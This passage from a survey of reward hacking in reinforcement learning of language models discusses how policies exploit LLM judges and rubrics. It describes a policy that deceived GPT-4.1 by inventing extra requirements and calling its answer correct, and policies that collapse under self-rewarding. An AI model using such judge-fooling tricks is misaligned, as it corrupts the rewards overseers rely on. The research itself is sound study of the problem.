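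The pairwise policy used a different deception. In the example that Liu and colleagues printed, it did attempt the task, which was to write a short program. It then restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met, and repeatedly called the answer correct and complete. GPT-4.1 treated the extra requirements as the user's and marked the other answer down for not addressing them.

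Arena-Hard's instructions for hard prompts tell the judge to write its own answer before comparing the candidates, which should give it an independent standard. In this example, the answer GPT-4.1 wrote as judge reproduced the policy's program, including the invented format.

This weakens the evidence from any benchmark that a language model grades, including the Arena-Hard gains that Bhaskar and colleagues reported for their chat models. Those runs ended long before the point where the reference score accelerated here, so this kind of deception is less likely in them, but a benchmark score can't rule it out. Training with a reasoning judge also doesn't inevitably produce the deception. The two Qwen policies did not match the Llama policy's performance on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

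### Agreement with the reference did not predict the outcome

Before training the policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores matched the reference on 738 fixed examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On the scale below, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Reference score during training |
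|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Peaked, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Peaked, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Hacking, as without reasoning |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Hacking, as without reasoning |
| 4B, distilled from long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled from long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 4-billion-parameter distilled judge agreed with the reference less than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did, but the policies trained with it scored far higher on the reference by the end. The two judges with agreement of about 86 also had opposite results. A developer who chose a judge by agreement alone would have picked the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics, which the policies hacked.

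The test examples came from other models, as in the reward-model benchmarks, so they contained few or none of the strange answers the policies later learned to write.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found a similar reversal in mathematics. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one run. The first exploit could be predicted by multiplying how often the starting model wrote a certain kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show either rate. The researchers had first trained the policies to write these worthless answers occasionally, because small models otherwise almost never did.

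### Why distillation mattered

The researchers changed one part of the method at a time and found that reasoning alone wasn't enough to prevent hacking. Judges that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, without seeing the reference's reasoning, were hacked in much the same way as non-reasoning judges. An untrained Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge, soon gave the policies high scores, but their scores from the reference improved very little.

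The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues distilled three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge from short, medium and long reasoning by the reference model. These versions generated about 43, 200 and 980 tokens per verdict, respectively. Policies trained with the short version hacked it most severely. The medium version generally trained stronger policies, but on average they were weaker than those trained with the long version.

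Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge learns something from the reference's reasoning that it does not learn from the scores alone. The ablations fit this conclusion, but part of what the judge learns may be the reference's weaknesses. If the small judge fails on the same answers as the reference, GPT-OSS-120B, a policy that learns to fool one will also fool the other, and its reference score will keep rising. The experiment on reasoning length is ambiguous for the same reason. The reference score came from GPT-OSS-120B reasoning at length, so the judge distilled from long reasoning was also the one whose training most resembled the reference.

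Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment is a useful comparison because their reference judge did not reason before giving its verdict. They also trained both reasoning judges and direct judges, which answer without reasoning, on the reference judge's preferences. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. When the policy and judge had 4 billion parameters each, the peak was 961 with the direct judge and 803 with the reasoning judge.

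In both studies, the judges whose training most resembled how the reference judges tended to produce the policies that the reference rated highest. Errors shared by the judges and the reference would explain this, though neither study tested this directly. The studies also differ in other ways. Raychev and colleagues used a form of DPO that collects new responses during training. They trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning without distillation from the reference, as Liu and colleagues did with the judges that failed. The main results from Raychev and colleagues cover 460 steps, less time than Liu and colleagues' policies took to reach the rapid rise. A limited check with another learned judge as the reference was inconclusive.

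A short written critique may not help either. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies of about 1.5 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics and graded the results with GPT-OSS-120B. They compared judges that wrote a critique before each verdict, wrote one after it, or wrote none. Writing the critique before the verdict gave the best average in three of 16 settings, while writing it after the verdict did so in 12. With the weaker of the two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, writing it after the verdict was best or tied for best in every setting. They suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict.

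Many of those differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. A critique written after the verdict can't affect it, so any advantage over writing no critique must come from the changed instructions or from chance. Asking for a brief critique is a much weaker intervention than training a judge to write a thousand tokens of reasoning, so these results are only indirect evidence about reasoning judges.

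### Tests with a hidden answer key

Researchers can avoid relying on the doubtful reference score by using math problems with known answers. They can hide the answer key from the judge, train the policy only on the judge's verdicts, and then use the key to measure whether the policy has improved.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, did this with grade-school problems and judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. For a policy of 0.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% of new problems at the start, the results with three Qwen2.5 judges were:

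| Judge | Problems solved at step 150 | Answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9% | 68%, 100% |
| 3B | 25% | 57%, 91% |
| 7B | 33% | 47%, 58% |

The larger judges did less damage, but none produced a detectable gain. Training the same policy directly on the answer key didn't clearly help either, so the judges don't fully explain the lack of progress. The evidence is better for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. Training on the answer key improved its accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge raised it by more than 3.7 points at any stage, a gain small enough to be noise.

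A judge's size only roughly predicts how well it resists accepting wrong answers. Wang took the kinds of wrong answer that a judge initially rejected and compared acceptance rates before and after training to measure what share of them the judge came to accept. For three judges from different model families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this share ranged from 37% to 85%.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used a hidden key to test whether answers that fool one judge fool others too. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from its own verdicts on its answers. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Other judges then graded the wrong answers from before and after training:

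| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 44% | 55% |

None of the other judges had taken part in the training, so their rising acceptance supports the lesson from Arena-Hard, and here an answer key showed that the answers were wrong. The size of the effect depends on the setting. Zhou made the policy answer without showing any reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that it could make convincing. When the policy could reason, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was roughly 9 to 13 percentage points, compared with 74 when it could not.

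Adding judges to a panel helps less when the judges share weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that the combined verdict of nine frontier judges is only about as informative as that of two independent judges. Evaluating a policy with a judge from another company is still better than reusing the training judge, but it isn't an independent test of quality.

### Judges that commit to an answer first

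Zhou found a much more effective defence for mathematics, which is to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. Telling the judge to re-solve the problem while checking the candidate's answer helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Making it commit first reduced this to 1.2%. When Zhou used this kind of judge as the training reward, it accepted no wrong answers throughout the run.

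This works because a judge that reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its rate of wrong acceptances therefore can't exceed its error rate, which was about 7% on these problems.

The argument requires the judge's answer to be independent of the candidate answer. GPT-4.1's copied program shows how this can fail when the judge can see a candidate answer designed to influence it. Hiding the candidate answer until the judge has finished its own would prevent the copying. Comparing the two would still be difficult for essays or medical advice, where good answers rarely match and someone has to decide which differences matter.

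*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) proposes a judge whose scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 should be correct, even as the policy changes. Such a judge would give little reward to an answer it had no good reason to accept. Checking that calibration holds requires correct labels for the policy's latest answers, and when no program can check those answers, people or another judge must supply the labels.

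## Rewards that change while training runs

Reward models, judges and rubrics usually stay fixed throughout a training run while the policy changes. Some researchers blame this for reward hacking and propose updating the reward along with the policy.

### The case against a fixed reward

Suppose a rubric asks for a "well-organized" answer, and the judge accepts any answer that opens with a bulleted summary. If the rubric never changes, this trick earns credit at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* notes that large rubric collections repeat generic criteria like this one across many prompts, so a trick that works on one prompt also works on many others.

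A fixed reward also depends on what its makers expected the policy to write, and those expectations go out of date. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) describe an open model that searches the web and writes research reports. In a side experiment, they trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, and some of its responses contained Python code. Few people writing a rubric for a survey paper would think to forbid code. Razin and colleagues found a similar weakness in a reward model trained only on other models' responses.

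Changing the reward during training can make a trick raise the score less reliably, and it can also add new information about which answers are good. A judge that always scores disclaimers as good advice will keep doing so until new information corrects it, however often the criteria change.

### Fresh preference labels

An older remedy is to update the reward model with new human judgements:

1. People compare pairs of responses from the current policy.
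2. The developer retrains the reward model on the new comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
3. The policy trains against the new reward model for a while, and the cycle repeats.

The new information comes from outside the model and concerns the kind of response the policy now writes. But it is expensive, because each cycle needs another batch of human labels.

Gao and colleagues' untested formula for retraining the reward model implies diminishing returns. It divides a run into k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, and assumes that every stage repeats the start of the original curve. This adds dβ log k to the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, as in the earlier example, a run to 20 nats gains 1.79 with a single reward model. A second adds 1.24, a third 0.73 and a fourth 0.51. If each batch of labels costs the same, the gain per dollar falls with each batch. The formula is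 probably optimistic for many stages, because it assumes that gains start as steeply in every stage as in the first, no matter how good the policy has become.

Collecting new responses during training is not enough to keep it stable if the same flawed judge labels them all. Raychev and colleagues collected new responses throughout their story-writing runs but kept the judge fixed, and the reference score still peaked and then fell.

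Developers can also combine several reward models, so that a response has to satisfy all or most of them. Such an ensemble does not change during training and helps only where its members make different mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* notes that developers have to train and run the extra models. It cites a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues which found, in the words of its title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

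### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout*, from Scale AI, proposes a much cheaper change:

1. For each prompt, the training program drops a random fraction of the rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three.
2. The judge grades every response on the full rubric, but the reward counts only the remaining criteria.
3. All responses to the prompt share the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them.
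4. The next training step draws a new selection.

This needs no extra calls to the judge. It also adds no information, since the criteria and the judge stay the same.

The idea is that a trick aimed at one criterion pays only when that criterion is in play. Take two answers that each beat their group's average by one point on the full rubric. One gets the whole point from a single criterion, and the other gets a tenth of a point from each of ten. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, then

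average lead = (1 − f) × full lead

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum of the squared contributions

With f = 0.5, both answers lead by half a point on average, but the lead from a single criterion has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.16 for the lead from ten. Dropout therefore makes the reward for the single-criterion trick noisier, but no smaller on average than the reward for the broad improvement. Noisy rewards slow learning, so the policy should pick up single-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. The paper offers this as intuition, not as an established mechanism, and the calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

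The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a reference score on separate prompts with their own rubrics, HealthBench Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

In the untreated medical run with the largest model, the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell to about 28% by step 600. GPT-4o-mini's score on the same test prompts climbed to 72%. Dropout changed the later part of the run much more than the peak:

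| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

In science, the untreated run fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The runs with dropout fell 18.0 and 16.4 points, so the better setting prevented only about a quarter of the decline. At that point the training judge still accepted 88% of the criteria, but Claude, the stronger judge, rejected about two-fifths of those accepted criteria. A developer who can grade checkpoints with the stronger judge could stop near the peak and would gain little from dropout.

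The researchers extended the untreated run and the 50% run to two full passes through the data, well past the turning point, and the gap between them persisted. The untreated policy's late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. In science, all of its late answers hit the length limit, so some of the decline in science may come from runaway length.

Nearly every result comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which was trained twice with half the criteria dropped. Over steps 400 to 600, one of these runs averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the run that kept all the criteria. The two-point gain for the larger medical model could also be chance. The gains in science are larger, between 2 and 7 points, and appear at all three model sizes.

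Dropping individual criteria works poorly when several repeat the same requirement. One medical rubric, about an elbow injury in small children, has separate criteria for the peak age range and for stating that range as "2 to 3 years". If three criteria repeat one requirement, dropping each independently with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. The paper's variant, block dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, which removes the requirement half the time. It raised the late reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is again for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, but it disappears if one compares the block runs with the better of the two ordinary dropout runs.

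### Rubrics rewritten during training

Other methods add criteria as the policy reveals new faults and strengths. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start from rubrics that people wrote and extend them at every step:

1. The current policy writes eight responses to a prompt. A comparison model, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more.
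2. A separate language model, o3-mini, compares them in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the useful differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new ones.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

For example, someone asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric only requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. Two answers that mention this both get full marks, even if one adds something useful and the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. Comparing them could produce a criterion that separates them.

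Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound on the error in the training gradient. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. The error is then at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a criterion to the rubric tightens the bound if the criterion is part of true quality and has the right weight. The bound doesn't cover the case where o3-mini invents a criterion that good answers need not meet.

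They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for three passes through the data. On general prompts, the results were:

| Training reward | Held-out human rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Fixed human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With criteria from the starting model's responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
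| With criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The new criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points over fixed rubrics, but only by 2.4 after correcting for length. The third row is a useful control because its extra criteria come from responses that don't change as the policy learns. Those criteria produced most of the gain on held-out rubrics, so much of that gain seems to come from having more criteria. Updating the criteria as the policy learned mattered more on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where language models pick the winners.

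In separate training on expert science and mathematics rubrics, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, was 38.1%, compared with 36.2% with fixed rubrics. The difference is about four of the test's 198 questions.

With 1,500 general prompts, three passes and eight comparisons per visit, the extra judging takes 36,000 calls to o3-mini, and the grader has to check nearly twice as many criteria. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which revises a rubric separately for each prompt, also needs more computation with every round of revision. It warns that the model comparing responses may misjudge those whose quality it can't verify.

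Rezaei and colleagues instruct o3-mini to base every criterion on one of the responses and not on its own knowledge, so little of the new information in their method comes from outside. But o3-mini still selects which differences count as improvements, so its preferences affect the reward. Rezaei and colleagues also report no turning point in the run with fixed rubrics, so their results can't show whether new criteria would delay a decline.

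### Criteria from web searches

Shao and colleagues bring in outside information by searching for it. Their method works as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the documents it finds. These criteria stay in use throughout.
2. During training, the policy makes several attempts at the question, each with its own searches, and writes a report with citations.
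3. GPT-4.1 reads the attempts and the retrieved text. It adds criteria that reward newly found facts, and others that penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the reports.
5. The program discards the added criteria on which all reports score the same. It keeps a limited number of the rest, choosing those whose scores vary most, to hold down the cost of grading.

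Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks of long reports from 53.9 to 65.6. OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 64.9. Language models graded the reports using rubrics that people had written or checked.

Only a small part of the 11.7-point gain seems to depend on changing the rubric. When Shao and colleagues kept only the initial search-based criteria, the average score was at most 2 points lower, although the gap widened as training went on. In a shorter comparison of fixed rubrics, training with search-based rubrics gave a score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for rubrics that a model wrote from memory.

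A weaker judge also worked fairly well. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, wrote the new criteria and graded the reports, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. Qwen3-8B wrote its criteria from the finished reports alone, without the text that the policy had retrieved, so these criteria drew on less outside information than those in the main run.

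Some of Shao and colleagues' runs lasted up to 4,000 steps, far beyond step 240, where the reference score peaked in the untreated medical run described above. The final run took 27,000 GPU hours. Some benchmark scores that had looked flat improved with longer training. The fixed-rubric run apparently fell behind without collapsing, so the comparison shows that changing the rubrics sped up improvement, not that it prevented overoptimisation. The models with the highest training reward did not always do best on the benchmarks, and Shao and colleagues suspect that some policies had learned the training judge's preferences.

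Choosing the criteria whose scores vary most also carries a risk. *Rubric Dropout* tested POW3R, which gives such criteria more weight within a fixed rubric. In medicine, its reference score late in training was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the untreated run. The researchers suggest that the criteria on which responses differ most may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit. They tested a simplified version of POW3R in a single run, so the result is more a reason for caution than a finding about DR Tulu.

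### A critic with an outside check

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a second model to look for the policy's mistakes. In their main experiment, the policy writes short biographies:

1. The policy writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic names one claim in each biography that it thinks is false.
3. An outside validator checks that claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise, the policy earns 1 and the critic 0.
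5. Both models learn from the results, so the critic has to find new mistakes as the policy stops making the old ones.

A biography is fully correct only if its worst claim is correct. The method therefore trains the policy against the critic's best attempt at finding the worst claim:

maximise over policies, minimise over critics: average of R(prompt, response, claim)

where R is 1 if the claim passes the check and 0 if it fails. A perfect critic would make it unnecessary to check anything else.

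In tests where Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, training with 77,000 checks raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks. Training on ArmoRM, a fixed reward model, reached 72.3%.

Wu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately, with a 4-billion-parameter policy:

| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct |
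|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic learns, validator gives random answers | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Critic frozen, validator works | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic learns, validator works | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Training made the policy slightly worse when the validator gave random answers. A constantly changing reward doesn't help unless it is connected to the truth.

The frozen critic produced the highest share of correct claims, partly because the policy made fewer claims overall. Only the learning critic increased the number of correct claims. This is the clearest evidence here that a reward should be updated as the policy changes, though the policy trained with the learning critic also made more false claims.

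In a programming experiment with a similar result, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. The policy trained with the frozen critic solved 92.1% of HumanEval problems and the one trained with the learning critic solved 93.3%, a difference of about two problems out of 164.

In the biography experiment, the same fact-checking tool served as the validator and supplied the final score. A policy that exploited the tool's mistakes would have scored well on both, so the experiment couldn't have revealed that kind of turning point. Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to stories and scientific writing, but a validator can't look up a story's quality as it can a birth date, so another judge would have to serve as the validator.

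### Giving criteria to programs

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric fixed and try to make it harder to exploit. They train a model to answer questions about images. A program checks every criterion it can, and a judge handles those that need interpretation, such as whether an explanation matches a reference. If a question asks for the time on a clock, for example, a language model extracts the time from the response and the program compares it with the correct time.

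The extracting model is never given the correct answer, so it can't copy that answer into an incomplete response. Neither the extracting model nor the judge is given the image, so they can't solve the problem themselves and credit the policy for it. A response that clearly fails an essential criterion earns no reward, so meeting optional criteria can't make up for the failure.

About 61% of the criteria in the data for training the grading model went to programs. Yu and colleagues tested that grading model on ordinary responses and on others that they had built to deserve no credit:

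| Grading method | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Wrongly accepted, no final answer | Wrongly accepted, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs where possible, correct answer hidden | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Programs where possible, correct answer visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| Judge only | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

A comparison based on accuracy on ordinary responses would have favoured the judge alone. Using programs and hidden answers reduced the errors that a policy could exploit, but many remained.

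Yu and colleagues trained policies for 1,000 steps, using either their method or a simpler one that checked only the final answer. Their method's average over 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, depending on the training data. On many benchmarks, the simpler method levelled off or declined while theirs held steady or kept improving, even though their rubric never changed. That counts against the view that a fixed target is the main cause of hacking. However, both methods used programs, so the training runs don't show what would have happened with a judge alone. The averages also come from each run's best checkpoint.

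These tasks have answer keys, which provide the correct answers as outside information. In medical advice, a program could check a dose against a published limit, but a judge would still have to decide whether the answer explained the risks clearly.

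## A model rewarded for agreeing with itself

A policy can also supply its own reward. The developer has it answer the same question many times and reinforces the most common answer, or reinforces whatever it writes most confidently. Like the rewards in the previous section, this one changes as the policy changes, but it includes no information from a person, stronger model or search engine.

Most researchers who study these rewards use mathematics problems and hide the answer key from training, as Wang and Zhou did in their tests of judges. The key gives them an exact reference score, which a panel of models cannot, and the score is so easy to compute that they can track its whole rise and fall.

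### Votes, confidence and reference texts

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), use a majority vote:

1. The policy writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each and finds the most common one.
3. A response earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO updates the policy on 32 of the responses, and the updated policy casts the next votes.

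Voting works at first because a model's most frequent answers tend to be right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers from a small Qwen2.5 model for each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Frequent answers were mostly correct and rare ones mostly wrong, but answers of intermediate frequency could be either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal account of when the winning answer is reliable.

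Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), rewards confidence, so it needs no final answer to count. Before writing each token, the policy assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The reward is

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(uniform distribution ‖ policy's distribution)

where the uniform distribution gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split scores 0, a 90–10 split 0.51 nats and a 99–1 split 1.61. A developer could apply this to an essay or to medical advice, but nothing in the formula depends on whether the text is right.

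Tang et al.'s method, JEPO, needs a reference text, such as an existing proof. The policy writes some reasoning, and the reward is the log-probability that it then assigns to the reference. The ideal objective is the log of the reference's average probability over all the reasoning the policy might write. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logs is never higher than the log of the average, so JEPO raises a lower bound on that objective. For example, if two attempts give the reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the average log is −1.61 and the log of the average is −1.39. Averaging the probabilities of several attempts before taking the log tightens the bound.

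The reference comes from outside the model and differs from question to question, so a policy gains little by writing the same thing every time. Tang et al. report that JEPO is competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning on verifiable mathematics and does better on semi-verifiable data and unverifiable proofs. But JEPO is biased toward the reference. Sound reasoning that leads to a different proof earns little if it doesn't make the reference's wording more likely.

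### Ten questions

Suppose a policy is trained with majority voting on ten questions. On six of them, it is right 60% of the time. On the other four, it is right 30% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 48%. With enough samples, the majority answer is right on the six and wrong on the four.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what happens next. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for one round multiplies the probability of every response that ends in the winning answer by e^(1/β), then rescales. The odds of the winning answer therefore grow by that factor. If the factor is 2 and each round reaches its optimum, the numbers are:

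| Round | Accuracy on the six | Accuracy on the four | Average accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 48% | 64% |
| 1 | 75% | 18% | 52% | 78% |
| 2 | 86% | 10% | 55% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% | 57% | 93% |
| 5 | 98% | 1% | 59% | 98% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The policy settles on its most common answer to each question, and accuracy converges to 60%. It hasn't learned any answer it didn't already favour, since a majority vote over the starting model's answers would also have scored 60%. The reward rises on all ten questions, including the four where the policy is getting worse.

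He and colleagues prove this convergence under the assumptions that the winning answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable. The first assumption can fail when groups are small. If a question has only two possible answers and the policy gets it right 60% of the time, the wrong answer wins 17% of the time in groups of eight and ties another 23%. In groups of 64, it wins about 4% of the time.

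Accuracy never falls in this example, but the reward would not prevent it from falling. A policy that answers "1" to all ten questions always agrees with itself and earns a reward of 100%, but it is right only when the answer is 1. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that this is an optimal policy for the majority-vote reward, and that training can be expected to find it when that is easier than learning to solve the problems.

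### The early gains

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the test questions themselves, without the answers. These are some of their results, as the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
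| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

AIME and AMC are American school competitions, and AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. On MATH-500, the larger Qwen-Math model's learning curve was close to that of a run trained on the real answers.

The trained models also scored higher than a vote among their answers before training, which can't happen in the ten-question example. He and colleagues had the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B vote with 1,024 answers per question, and it scored 50.8%. After training, its single answers averaged 68.1%. The example treats each question separately, but in a real model, training on one question changes the answers to others. He and colleagues showed this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a confidence reward on six problems, one at a time. The highest-reward response to these problems was mostly wrong, yet the model's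 answers to two other problems went from wrong to right.

Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36% of those of medium difficulty. It also wrote the most on the easiest problems, averaging 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71% of the easiest problems and averaged 624 tokens on them. A model that does worse on easier problems while writing more is probably failing to finish or to present its answer properly.

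Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 12 and eight responses give 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The vote wrongly picks 3, but the last six responses are also wrong and correctly receive 0, so six of the eight rewards are correct. GRPO still reinforces the two responses that gave 3 and discourages the rest, so a high share of correct rewards doesn't show that training is moving the model towards the right answer.

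With confidence rewards, there is direct evidence about what improves early on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested self-certainty and two related measures. They sorted the MATH-500 answers of Qwen2.5-3B by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format:

| Training step | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
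| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The paper gives the last total as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261. A benchmark that requires the format would show a gain of 28 problems by step 20, although the model was getting no more answers right. By step 40 the gain was gone and the model was solving fewer problems. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little from this kind of training.

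### What happens in longer runs

In *No Free Lunch*, accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, or about a third of the 7,500 training problems, then declined and eventually fell below the starting model's. Zhang and colleagues think the policy became overconfident. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning, became rarer during training, falling from 0.7% to 0.3% of Qwen2.5-3B's output over 80 steps. Qwen2.5-Math, which was trained on far more mathematics, kept improving.

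Training with majority voting stays stable for longer. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on problems from other competitions. On 12,000 problems from the MATH collection and 919 older AIME problems, voting roughly matched training on the real answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, voting did about as well at first, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final performance reached with real answers, and then accuracy collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the policy answered every problem with a few incoherent words followed by the answer 1, which is the degenerate optimum from the example. The MATH run also collapsed when training continued past two passes through the data.

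The reward and the KL divergence both jumped suddenly when the collapse on DAPO happened, and a developer could see both jumps without an answer key. Scores from Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also suddenly rose faster once a policy had learned to deceive them, so a jump like this seems a good reason to stop and read the outputs.

He and colleagues asked whether better settings would prevent the collapse. They tested majority voting and four confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning each separately, and nearly every run eventually declined. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through DAPO. The rewards failed in different ways:

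- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, because every extra token multiplies in another number below 1.
- Rewarding low entropy (little uncertainty about the next token) produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict.
- Voting and self-certainty declined most slowly.

A KL penalty delayed the collapse under voting by only about 40 steps. Drawing more responses per question made the policy collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses and within 220 with 16, but lasted the full pass with eight or fewer. More responses make the vote more reliable, but they also push the policy harder towards the winning answer. The 4-billion-parameter model collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion one.

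Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under voting gained more from later training on real answers. He et al. propose using the time to collapse to choose a starting model, which takes less than a fifth of the tokens of full training runs. They say this requires no answer key. But they mark collapse at the point when fewer than 1% of rewards are accurate, and measuring accuracy as they define it requires the key.

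### Why small training sets are safer

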